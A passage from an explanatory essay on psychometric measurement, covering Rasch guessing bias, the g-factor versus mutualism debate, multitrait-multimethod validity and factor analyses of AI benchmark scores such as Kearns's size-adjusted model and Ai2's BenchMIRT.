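The model keeps these respondents in the right order but distorts the distances between them. A pupil who improves from −3 to −1 appears to gain about 0.7 units, while one who improves from 1 to 3 appears to gain 1.9. The order can also be wrong if respondents answer different questions. Someone with an ability of −2 who takes questions with a difficulty of −2 gets 62.5% right, and the Rasch model places them at −1.49, below the weaker respondent who took the harder questions.

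Andrich, Marais and Humphry (2016), in *Controlling Guessing Bias in the Dichotomous Rasch Model*, studied a national reading test that puts pupils from different school years on one scale. Removing the bias from guessing stretched the scale unevenly and raised the most proficient pupils relative to the others. An analysis that ignored guessing had underestimated how much pupils progress over seven years of schooling.

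Correcting for guessing helps the strongest pupils most, even though they guess least. Analysts of a real test must estimate the questions' difficulty as well as the pupils' ability, and lucky guesses make hard questions look easier than they are. *Person Proficiency Estimates in the Dichotomous Rasch Model* explains that removing likely guesses raises the estimated difficulty of the hard questions. Pupils who can answer them then get more credit.

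Adding a guessing parameter helps only if it describes how people guess. The three-parameter model gives each question a fixed guessing rate, whereas *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* (2026) treats guessing as a trait of the person. It suggests that later models should let guessing depend on both the question and the person. The choice can affect comparisons between groups. In simulations for *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (2026), some respondents answered too fast to have tried. Models that ignored this, or treated it only as a characteristic of the person, underestimated the difference in ability between two groups by up to 0.16 standard deviations. Models that handled each rapid answer separately were off by at most 0.04.

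### Other errors and where they lead

When a test depends on several traits and the analyst fits a model with only one, the estimate is a compromise between the traits that depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 40 Rasch questions with a difficulty of 0, of which 30 test algebra and 10 test geometry. A respondent with an ability of 1 in algebra and −1 in geometry gets an estimate of about 0.47, and someone with the opposite profile gets about −0.47. If the test had 10 algebra questions and 30 geometry questions, their estimates would be swapped. With 20 of each, both respondents would get 0, the same as someone who is average in algebra and geometry.

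Answers that depend on each other cause two different problems. One concerns what the factor means. Suppose three items each have a loading of 0.6 on reading ability, so that all their correlations are 0.36. The first two items are about the same passage, and knowing its subject helps with both, which raises their correlation to 0.56. The formula for three correlated tests now gives

$$a_1^2 = a_2^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.36}{0.36} = 0.56, \qquad a_3^2 = \frac{0.36 \times 0.36}{0.56} = 0.23$$

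The estimated loadings are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.48. The fitted factor has shifted towards familiarity with the passage, so the one item free of that influence looks like the worst measure of reading. The model fits perfectly because three loadings can reproduce any three such correlations exactly. With a fourth item from a different passage, the analyst could compare $r_{12}r_{34}$ with $r_{13}r_{24}$. These products would be 0.20 and 0.13, but they would be equal if a single factor explained the correlations.

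The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. In an extreme case, a test has ten passages with five questions each, and each respondent gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong. The test then provides ten independent results, but the model is fitted as if there were 50, so its standard errors are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. White showed that standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified and proposed more general ones. The sandwich estimator, a corrected standard error described in Stanford University's lecture notes, uses the variation in the data instead of the variation the model predicts. Applied to whole passages, it would give the right margin of error here, but the estimate would still be the best fit of a wrong model.

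A wrong curve stretches or squeezes the scale. If questions with a known difficulty of 0 really have a discrimination of 2, the Rasch model puts a respondent with an ability of 1 at 2. If they have a discrimination of 0.5, it puts the same respondent at 0.5. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* warns that ignoring discrimination can bias both the average and the spread of estimated abilities. (The straight line that METR assumes between human time and difficulty is also a choice of curve.)

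Errors in the answer key compress ability estimates at the top of the scale, much as guessing does at the bottom. Suppose that 5% of the keyed answers are wrong and that strong respondents never pick them. A respondent with an ability of 5 then scores about 94% on questions with a difficulty of 0, and a Rasch model estimates their ability at 2.8. The estimate cannot exceed 2.94 for even the most able respondent, so a benchmark with such a key would make the best AI systems look more alike than they are.

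### A general factor without a general cause

A latent variable model can fit well even when nothing corresponds to its latent variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, cite a demonstration in which people toss a set of coins and a researcher scores heads as right and tails as wrong. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly. Checking the reliability would reveal the problem, since the tossers do not differ in ability, but other cases are harder to detect. A model with six types of person implies the same averages and covariances as a model with five continuous traits, so those statistics alone cannot show whether the "Big Five" personality factors are really five traits or six types.

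The longest dispute of this kind is about intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor, called *g*, accounts for much of the correlation. Charles Spearman, who introduced factor analysis, thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have proposed other explanations, including processing speed, working memory and brain size, but haven't agreed on one.

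Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that needs no general factor. In his sampling model, the mind contains a large number of independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. Tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. If test 1 uses a random share $p_1$ of the bonds and test 2 a share $p_2$, and all bonds matter equally, the expected correlation is

$$r_{12} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1}\sqrt{p_2}} = \sqrt{p_1}\,\sqrt{p_2}$$

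This correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test, just as in a one-factor model. Tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the bonds correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, as would three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. In Thomson's model, the loading measures how much of the mind a test uses.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, raised three objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they ought to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to overlap a great deal. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these empirical claims are robust and point out that a newer version of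 the sampling model does predict specific patterns of correlation.

The mutualism model assumes that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

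$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of one cognitive process, $a_i$ is its growth rate and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach by itself. $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps process $i$. The values of $K_i$ differ between people, but the values of $M_{ij}$ are the same for everyone.

A simulation of 16 processes in 1,000 people used three sets of assumptions. With independent limits and no help between processes, the correlations were near zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5, which amounts to assuming something like *g*, the processes also correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted well. The third set made the limits independent again but let the processes help each other, with every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and one factor again fitted well.

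We can work out why. Growth stops when each process equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other processes. Solving the 16 equations gives

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

A person's memory, vocabulary and reasoning all contain the same sum of 16 limits, so the three abilities correlate at 0.51. The sum behaves statistically like a common factor, but it is not a single attribute, since one person can have a high sum because of memory and another because of language.

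A larger sample would not help to choose between the explanations, because a mutualism model in which every process helps every other equally implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other versions of the mutualism model are not equivalent to any factor model. In a more realistic variant, van der Maas and colleagues divided the processes into four groups and set the strength of the help to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. The resulting data had four group factors with a general factor above them, which is the pattern that intelligence researchers usually find.

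Data on development may separate the explanations better than correlations at one age. The mutualism model predicts that test results in infancy correlate only weakly with adult intelligence, and a 1949 study found almost no correlation between tests in the first three years and tests at 18. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is already stable from about age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other develop. Two of the model's proponents have disputed his objection. All the explanations could also be partly right, as both papers on mutualism acknowledge.

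People who use test scores may reply that none of this matters much. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school achievement, job performance, income and health. A predictor does not have to be a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues accept this, and see nothing wrong with using *g* as a summary as long as nobody takes it for a single process or capacity. People who use AI benchmarks could make the same argument about the general factors that researchers find in them.

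The reply seems right for prediction in a population like the one the researchers studied. But if a factor is only a summary, Borsboom and colleagues argue, nothing justifies preferring the weights from a latent variable model to any others. Someone who wants to predict job performance should choose the weights that predict it best.

The cause also matters to anyone who wants to change the scores. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit on one process by 1 unit raises that process by 1.14 units and each of the other 15 by 0.19. In a one-factor model, improving what is specific to one test does not change scores on the other tests. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is correct, there is no point in looking for *g* in the genes or the brain.

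### One learning rate, three tasks

Models of learning seem less exposed to this problem than factor models, because they describe what a person does from one trial to the next. If the learning rate is a trait, a person should have roughly the same one in different tasks, or at least keep the same rank among the people tested.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who did three learning tasks in one session. The analysis covers the 247 with usable data for all three.

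| | Butterflies | Boxes | Key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to learn | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers | Which of two boxes has the coins; the answer switches without warning | Which of three keys goes with each picture |
| Feedback | A right choice pays 70% of the time, a wrong one 30% | The right box pays 75% of the time, the wrong one never | Always accurate |
| Mean learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
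| Mean learning rate after no reward | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

For each task, the researchers compared many models and chose one that fitted well and could reproduce the participants' behaviour in simulation. Yet the same people's estimates of an option's value moved 77% of the way towards a new reward in one task and 7% in another. The models' parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

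Some parameters partly preserved people's ranking across tasks. People with noisier choices in the butterfly task also tended to have noisier choices in the other two, and the learning rate after a reward followed the same pattern. These links were weak, with regression coefficients between 0.13 and 0.28 after controlling for age. Neither parameter was linked between the boxes and the key presses, the two tasks that had least in common. A parameter for forgetting was not linked between any of the tasks.

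The learning rate after no reward was the worst case. It mostly fell with age in the box task and rose with age in the key-press task, so two studies of how children learn from failure could reach opposite conclusions just by using different tasks. The tasks do reward different behaviour. An unrewarded key press is always wrong, but the right box gives no reward a quarter of the time, so someone who switches after every failure will often abandon it.

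Noisy estimates alone would also produce weak links between tasks. To check whether noise was the cause, Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that had the same parameters in every task, fitted the same models and repeated the analysis. In the simulated data, each parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. Most of the human correlations were significantly lower than the agents'. The exceptions were the learning rate after a reward between butterflies and boxes, and choice noise between butterflies and key presses.

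The gap has two broad explanations. People may adjust how they learn to suit the task, in which case the models could be right about each task even though the learning rate is not a fixed trait. Alternatively, the models may leave something out. The key-press model had separate parameters for working memory, and two of these predicted the learning rate in the butterfly task, whose model had none. The butterfly learning rate therefore seems to mix gradual learning with memory, much as one fitted ability mixed algebra with geometry. Eckstein and colleagues accept that misspecification could account for some of what they found. Using one model for all three tasks would not have shown which explanation was right, because any such model would have been too simple for some tasks or too complex for others.

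### Looking for the error

An analyst can extend a recovery study by simulating data from a rival model and fitting the favoured one. The rival is a three-parameter model in the guessing example and a model with no latent variable in the mutualism simulation. This shows the size and direction of the error if the rival were true, and whether the usual measures of fit would reveal the problem. In the guessing example, the favoured model preserves rankings on a common set of questions but makes gains at the bottom of the scale look much too small.

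Such a study can cover only the rival models somebody has thought of. It also can't show which model is true, and sometimes the two models share no parameter to compare. A mutualism model, for instance, has no true value of *g* to check the estimates against.

Pike and Robinson (2022) used simulation differently, to combine studies that had fitted different models to different tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* covered 27 studies with 3,085 participants, and no single parameter appeared in all the studies. A conventional meta-analysis suggested that patients chose less consistently than controls, by 0.215 standard deviations, with no clear difference in how fast they learned from punishment. Pike and Robinson then used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate that person's choices on five common tasks, and fitted a common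 set of models to the simulated choices. In this analysis, the difference in consistency fell to 0.003 standard deviations, and patients learned faster from punishment than controls, by 0.107.

The reversal is good evidence that the conclusion depends on the models, but weaker evidence for the new conclusion. The simulated people behave exactly as each original study's model prescribes, so any error in that model carries over to the simulated data. The method also assumes that people would keep the same parameters on a new task, but Eckstein and colleagues found that they mostly do not. The confidence interval for the punishment effect, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow for 3,085 people and must mostly reflect the large number of simulated choices.

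Predictive checks test whether the fitted model reproduces features of the real data. Suppose that half the questions in the guessing example had a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 0. The Rasch model would place the respondent with an ability of −3 at −1.80 and predict 77% right on the easy questions and 14% on the hard ones. The true figures are 62.5% and 29%. With hundreds of questions, this mismatch would be obvious. With ten of each kind, it is a difference of about 1.5 answers per set, which could easily be due to chance.

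In the original version, where every question has a difficulty of 0, no check on this respondent's answers could find anything wrong, because a Rasch respondent at −0.92 also gets each question right with 29% probability. White's several formal tests for misspecification would find nothing wrong either, since the smallest divergence is zero.

Predicting held-out answers has the same weakness if the analyst chooses them at random. The Rasch estimate of −0.92 exactly predicts the respondent's success rate on further questions of difficulty 0, but it predicts 89% on questions of difficulty −3, where the true rate is 62.5%. Holding out a whole kind of question, or a whole task, is therefore more informative. Even then, two models that assume different causes can predict equally well, as the mutualism and one-factor models do for new people who take the same tests.

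When the data cannot decide between assumptions, the analyst can at least report how much they matter. A sensitivity analysis refits the model under a range of assumptions. Here are the estimates for two respondents to the original test, one who gets 28.6% right and one who gets 96.4% right, under different guessing rates:

| Assumed guessing rate | Weak respondent | Strong respondent |
|---|---|---|
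| 0% | −0.92 | 3.30 |
| 10% | −1.35 | 3.19 |
| 20% | −2.12 | 3.07 |
| 25% | −3.00 | 3.00 |
| 28% | −4.85 | 2.96 |

The strong respondent's ability is about 3 under any of these assumptions. The weak respondent's could be almost anything below −0.9, and reporting only the Rasch estimate with its standard error would hide this uncertainty.

If a result stays the same when some assumptions are varied, that is evidence only that it doesn't depend on those assumptions. Pike and Robinson estimated their parameters in four ways and found higher punishment learning rates in patients each time. All four analyses used the same simulated choices, so their agreement cannot show that the original models were right about how the patients learn.

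## Checking a score against evidence outside the fitted model

A measurement model can fit its data perfectly and still misrepresent what produced them, as the Rasch model did when it placed the guessing respondent at −0.92. Results from a different kind of test, later performance or an experiment sometimes expose the mistake, but more answers of the same kind do not.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

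Psychologists usually distinguish convergent, discriminant, predictive and experimental evidence. The artificial mathematics test is convenient for trying them out because we know its score is $0.7C + 0.6N + E$, so test-taking skill $N$ affects the score nearly as much as mathematical ability $C$ does.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. Scores on the test correlate at 0.49 with teachers' ratings of mathematical ability, which do not depend on test-taking skill. The scores therefore can't consist only of noise and test-taking skill.

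Discriminant evidence is a low correlation with measures of something else. The mathematics test lacks this evidence, because it correlates at 0.36 with a history test although the two abilities are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case from 1936, in which three subtests of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

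Predictive evidence is a correlation between the score and some later outcome. It shows that the score reflects more than the quirks of one test on one day, but a score can predict well for the wrong reason. For instance, if the outcome is next year's written exam, test-taking skill will partly explain the correlation.

Researchers can gather experimental evidence by changing the construct or a nuisance factor and checking whether the score changes. Teaching that raises mathematical ability by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.7, while coaching that raises test-taking skill by the same amount raises it by 0.6. An experiment can separate the two influences even if they always occur together in the population, provided that the coaching does not change mathematical ability. AI evaluators can run a very simple version by testing an agent that does nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement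 Without Validity*, cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which such agents passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, so those passes did not reflect skill at booking flights.

### Crossing traits with methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix combines convergent and discriminant evidence. The researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. They illustrated it with invented numbers for three traits and three methods. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turns the traits into self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control (how far people think they control what happens to them), all measured in sixth-grade pupils. Here are the values for two of the methods, a questionnaire (Q) and a teacher's rating (T), with reliabilities in brackets:

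| | Esteem Q | Disclosure Q | Control Q | Esteem T | Disclosure T | Control T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem Q | (.89) | | | | | |
| Disclosure Q | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| Control Q | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| Esteem T | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| Disclosure T | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| Control T | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

The bold values are correlations between two measures of the same trait, and they should be well above zero. Each should also exceed the other values in its row and column of the lower left block, which are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. For self-esteem, 0.57 exceeds 0.22, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.11. All three traits meet both criteria easily.

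The bold values should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which is a harder test. The questionnaire passes because 0.57 is higher than 0.51 and 0.38. The teachers' ratings fail because a teacher's rating of self-esteem correlates at 0.68 with the same teacher's rating of self-disclosure, but at only 0.57 with the pupil's own answers about self-esteem. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences.

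The traits should also correlate in the same pattern whatever the method. In this matrix, self-esteem and self-disclosure are always the most highly correlated pair of traits, at 0.51 in the questionnaire, 0.68 in the ratings and 0.22 across the two.

Those three numbers also show how a shared method can be mistaken for a shared trait. If the two methods are independent and about equally reliable, the traits account for a correlation of about 0.22, and the method accounts for the remaining 0.46 in the teachers' ratings, perhaps because a teacher's general impression of a pupil influences every rating. A researcher who had only the ratings might conclude that self-esteem and self-disclosure are nearly the same thing.

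Most of Campbell and Fiske's real examples are worse than their invented one. One study measured 57 people's attitudes to authority by interview and with a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitude to one's father correlated at 0.40 across the two methods, but attitude to one's boss correlated at −0.10. Within the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But when one attitude came from the interview and the other from the checklist, the correlations were just 0.08 and 0.19. Even within the interviews, attitude to the boss correlated most strongly with attitude to peers (0.76), who are not authorities.

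*The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021) gives a more recent case, in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listen and how organised they are, two items on a checklist for attention deficit disorder. When the same person rated both items, the ratings correlated at 0.56 to 0.70. Ratings by different people correlated on average at 0.42 for the same item and 0.40 for different items. These correlations give hardly any evidence of two distinct symptoms, and a factor model of the ratings estimated the correlation between the two symptoms at 0.99.

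Schimmack also argues that researchers need at least three methods to estimate how valid each one is. With two methods, a correlation of 0.4 could come from two mediocre measures or from a good one and a poor one. Adding a third lets researchers calculate each method's validity with the formula for three correlated tests. For the question about listening, the common factor accounts for about 58% of the variance in mothers' ratings, 54% in fathers' and 35% in teachers'. But the formula assumes that the ratings correlate only because of the child's listening. Mothers and fathers see the child in the same home and probably talk about what they see, which would make their ratings look more accurate than they are and the teachers' ratings look less accurate than they are.

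A measure can also pass all these comparisons even if much of its variance comes from something other than what it is meant to measure. Suppose we add teachers' ratings of history to the artificial example. The correlation is 0.49 for the same ability measured by different methods, 0.36 for different abilities measured by the same method, and zero when both differ. This is the order Campbell and Fiske wanted, but ability accounts for slightly less than half of the variance in each score.

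A multitrait-multimethod matrix is less informative when all the measures in it correlate. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance. That factor might have reflected practical experience in a workshop, or the multiple-choice format and motivation to do well that all the questions shared. Campbell and Fiske called it "uninterpretable" until the matrix includes methods that differ more and traits that are less related.

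What counts as method depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in an anxiety questionnaire, but it is the construct for someone who studies acquiescence. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the trait and method sides of the matrix alike. In their example, 18,047 students reported on traits such as interest and enjoyment in five school subjects, and the subjects take the place of methods. They also apply Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to correlations between latent variables, which removes measurement error, and add significance tests.

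### Benchmarks that share a format

Benchmark designers rarely plan for such comparisons. Only about a third of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues compared a new benchmark with a similar one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had to assemble the data themselves for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their designers set out to measure, and correlated the models' rankings across benchmarks.

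Desai and colleagues left out four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike. They left out four more, which had free-text answers marked by exact match, after comparing their model rankings with those from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was only 0.25 on those four benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on ten others. This is probably because HELM puts worked examples in the prompt and Desai and colleagues did not, which changed what the benchmarks measured, as some models gave answers in a form that the marking rule could not read.

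Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge correlated strongly, which is good convergent evidence. But reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Desai and colleagues also fitted a Rasch-type model to pairs of benchmarks and predicted held-out answers. Giving each evaluated model separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark improved the predictions by 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks improved the predictions by 0.016. On this evidence, a pair of benchmark scores is not enough to support a claim that one model is better at reasoning and another at knowledge.

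Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several largely unrelated things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues describe the opposite problem, safety benchmarks that duplicate one another and correlate strongly. They fitted item response models to only eight benchmarks, with 192 language models, so each description may be accurate for the benchmarks it covers.

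Refusal and over-refusal were easier to tell apart. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that scored high on one kind of benchmark tended to score low on the other. Treating them as two separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. But a single tendency to refuse could produce the same pattern, because the two kinds of benchmark score refusal in opposite directions.

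Models' rankings often depended more on a benchmark's format than on its subject. Their rankings on one bias benchmark's gender questions were closer to their rankings on its race questions than to their rankings on gender questions in other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues then predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a scoring format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

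These coefficients can't fully separate format from subject, because nobody measured every concept in every format. The free-response refusal benchmarks, for instance, are among those marked by a language model. SGBench, however, tests refusal with multiple-choice questions, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the free-response refusal benchmarks.

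### A few dimensions behind many scores

Other researchers had already tried to summarise the correlations among capability benchmarks with a few factors. Kearns reviews three of these attempts.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues applied exploratory factor analysis to the HELM scores of 29 language models. They chose a three-factor solution and called the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the common variance, 33%. It correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is the usual measure of its size. The three-factor solution fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as one might expect with only 29 models.

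In 2024, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They first specified factors from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A two-factor model did fit. One factor affected every benchmark, with an average loading of 0.81, and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They named this factor "artificial general ability", after the *g* factor in human intelligence.

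Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, wanted to predict performance rather than explain it. Ordinary scaling laws predict a language model's performance from its size or training computation. They replaced size with the first three principal components of seven benchmark scores from 77 models. These components accounted for 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone for about 80%. They then used an S-shaped curve to relate the components to performance on new tasks. The method predicted performance on complex tasks better than size or training computation did, even though it used only weaker models' results to forecast stronger models.

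The large percentages are less informative than they look. If $p$ standardised scores all correlate at $r$, the first principal component accounts for

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

of the variance. With seven benchmarks, an average correlation of about 0.77 is enough to produce 80%. The figure restates the average correlation, and (as with human intelligence) several different causes could lie behind it.

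In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly the benchmarks are related. They also found evidence of local dependence among the questions, so some of the agreement may come from questions that resemble each other.

### Is the largest factor just model size?

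Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in all three studies is a proxy for model size. Larger language models do better on nearly everything, so any method that extracts what the scores have in common will pick up size. Developers can look up a model's parameter count, so they don't need a latent variable to estimate it.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size an influence on several capabilities and then lets the capabilities influence the scores:

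$$\theta_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}, \qquad y_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\,\theta_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is language model $j$'s level of capability $k$, $n_j$ is its parameter count, and $u_{jk}$ is the part of the capability that size does not explain. $L_{ik}$ is the loading of task $i$ on capability $k$, and $e_{ij}$ is error specific to the task, such as trouble with its wording. An ordinary factor model omits the size term, $w_k \log n_j$. Ruan and colleagues' components have no separate error term $e_{ij}$, so they also include variation specific to the benchmarks used to compute them.

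The score $y_{ij}$ is accuracy transformed by $\log[(b-c)/(1-b)]$, up to a choice of zero and unit, where $b$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ is the share expected from guessing. This transformation undoes the S-shaped curve of the three-parameter model, so that a linear factor model can fit the result.

Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice tasks that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The 19 scores correlated at 0.64 on average. An ordinary factor model of the raw scores found one dominant factor, and size accounted for 47% of its variance. With the structured model, the dominance disappeared:

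| Scores | Size in the model? | Shares of common variance, two largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41% and 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% and 36% |

The middle row shows that the transformation removed the dominant factor before size entered the model, yet Kearns concludes that including size reveals the general factor to be illusory. The split may also depend on the choice of rotation.

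The evidence from model fit is also mixed. On the transformed scores, adding size slightly lowered the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, from 0.984 to 0.978. But it improved the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to the Bayesian one, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This large improvement shows that knowing a model's size helps to account for its scores, but it would do so whether or not the general factor was a real ability.

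Kearns compared the structured model with the method of Ruan and colleagues by holding out one task at a time and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relation between those capabilities and the held-out task on the lowest 80% of that task's scores, and used it to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

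Both methods therefore predict much better than size does, which counts against the idea that either measures only size. The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weaker. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and the structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, where chance alone would produce at least 12 wins 18% of the time. About 70% of the gap comes from one task, ordering events in time. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns also extracted the principal components from raw scores and the capabilities from transformed ones, so the transformation may explain part of the difference here too.

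A more basic objection to Kearns's argument is that if making a language model larger makes it more capable, any good measure of capability should correlate with size. Children's scores on a vocabulary test similarly rise with age, but the test still measures vocabulary rather than age.

Kearns's own figures allow a rough check. Suppose that a single ability produces all 19 scores. An average correlation of 0.64 means that this ability accounts for about 64% of the variance in each score, and something specific to the task accounts for the other 36%. Suppose also that size explains 47.4% of the variance in the ability, as it does for the dominant factor. If we hold size constant, the ability's contribution to each score shrinks to $0.64 \times 0.526 = 0.337$, while the specific part stays the same. The scores should then correlate at

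$$\frac{0.337}{0.337 + 0.36} = 0.48$$

If the common factor were only size, removing the effect of size from each score would reduce the average correlation to about zero. Kearns did this and found an average correlation of 0.48. The exact match with the calculation is partly luck, because Kearns used rank correlations and the calculation treats all the tasks alike. Still, we would expect this result if size were one cause of a broader ability, and it is hard to reconcile with the factor being merely a proxy for size.

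Models of the same size also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and those differences could raise many separate skills at once, so these data don't establish a single ability. To test for one, a developer could train a model further on a particular skill and see whether the others improve too. Kearns makes no causal claim from the data and recommends experiments on the models' internal workings.

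Whether to adjust for size depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for a job wants the most capable one, even if its capability comes from its size, so they have no reason to adjust. Someone testing whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct should adjust, because otherwise the difference between small and large models hides other differences.

Kearns's factors can plausibly be read as simple counting and parsing, semantic intuition, and multi-step reasoning. But all 19 tasks are multiple choice and come from one collection. As with the test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, data from a single format cannot show how much of the common factor is ability and how much is skill at the format.

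### Safety scores that depend on reasoning

The research institute Ai2 looked for the same kind of overlap question by question. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, uses results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. It fits an item response model with several abilities. With two, such a model is usually written

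$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}$$

where each question has a difficulty $d$ and a separate discrimination for each ability. Take an invented question with $d = 0$, a discrimination of 0.3 for safety and one of 1.2 for reasoning. A model one unit above average in safety and one unit below in reasoning answers correctly 29% of the time. A model with the opposite profile does so 71% of the time, so if this question belongs to a safety benchmark, the less safe model gets the better score.

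Ai2 did not tell the program what each benchmark was meant to measure. The program found two main dimensions. Ai2 named them safety and general reasoning because most jailbreak and harmful-content questions were associated with the first, and reasoning questions with the second. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. Repeating the analysis checks the fitting procedure, but it provides little evidence about whether "safety" is the right name.

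Some safety benchmarks tracked a dimension other than the one they were meant to measure. BBQ is meant to detect reliance on social stereotypes, but its scores tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. Desai and colleagues quote a BBQ question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or a reading error.

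Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion from whole-benchmark scores. Ignoring sign, BBQ accuracy's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023 that BBQ loaded on their reasoning factor. The agreement among three analyses with different methods is convergent evidence. An experiment could go further by swapping the names in the question. A model that relies on the stereotype should keep choosing the man, while one that reads carelessly should make mistakes in both directions. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

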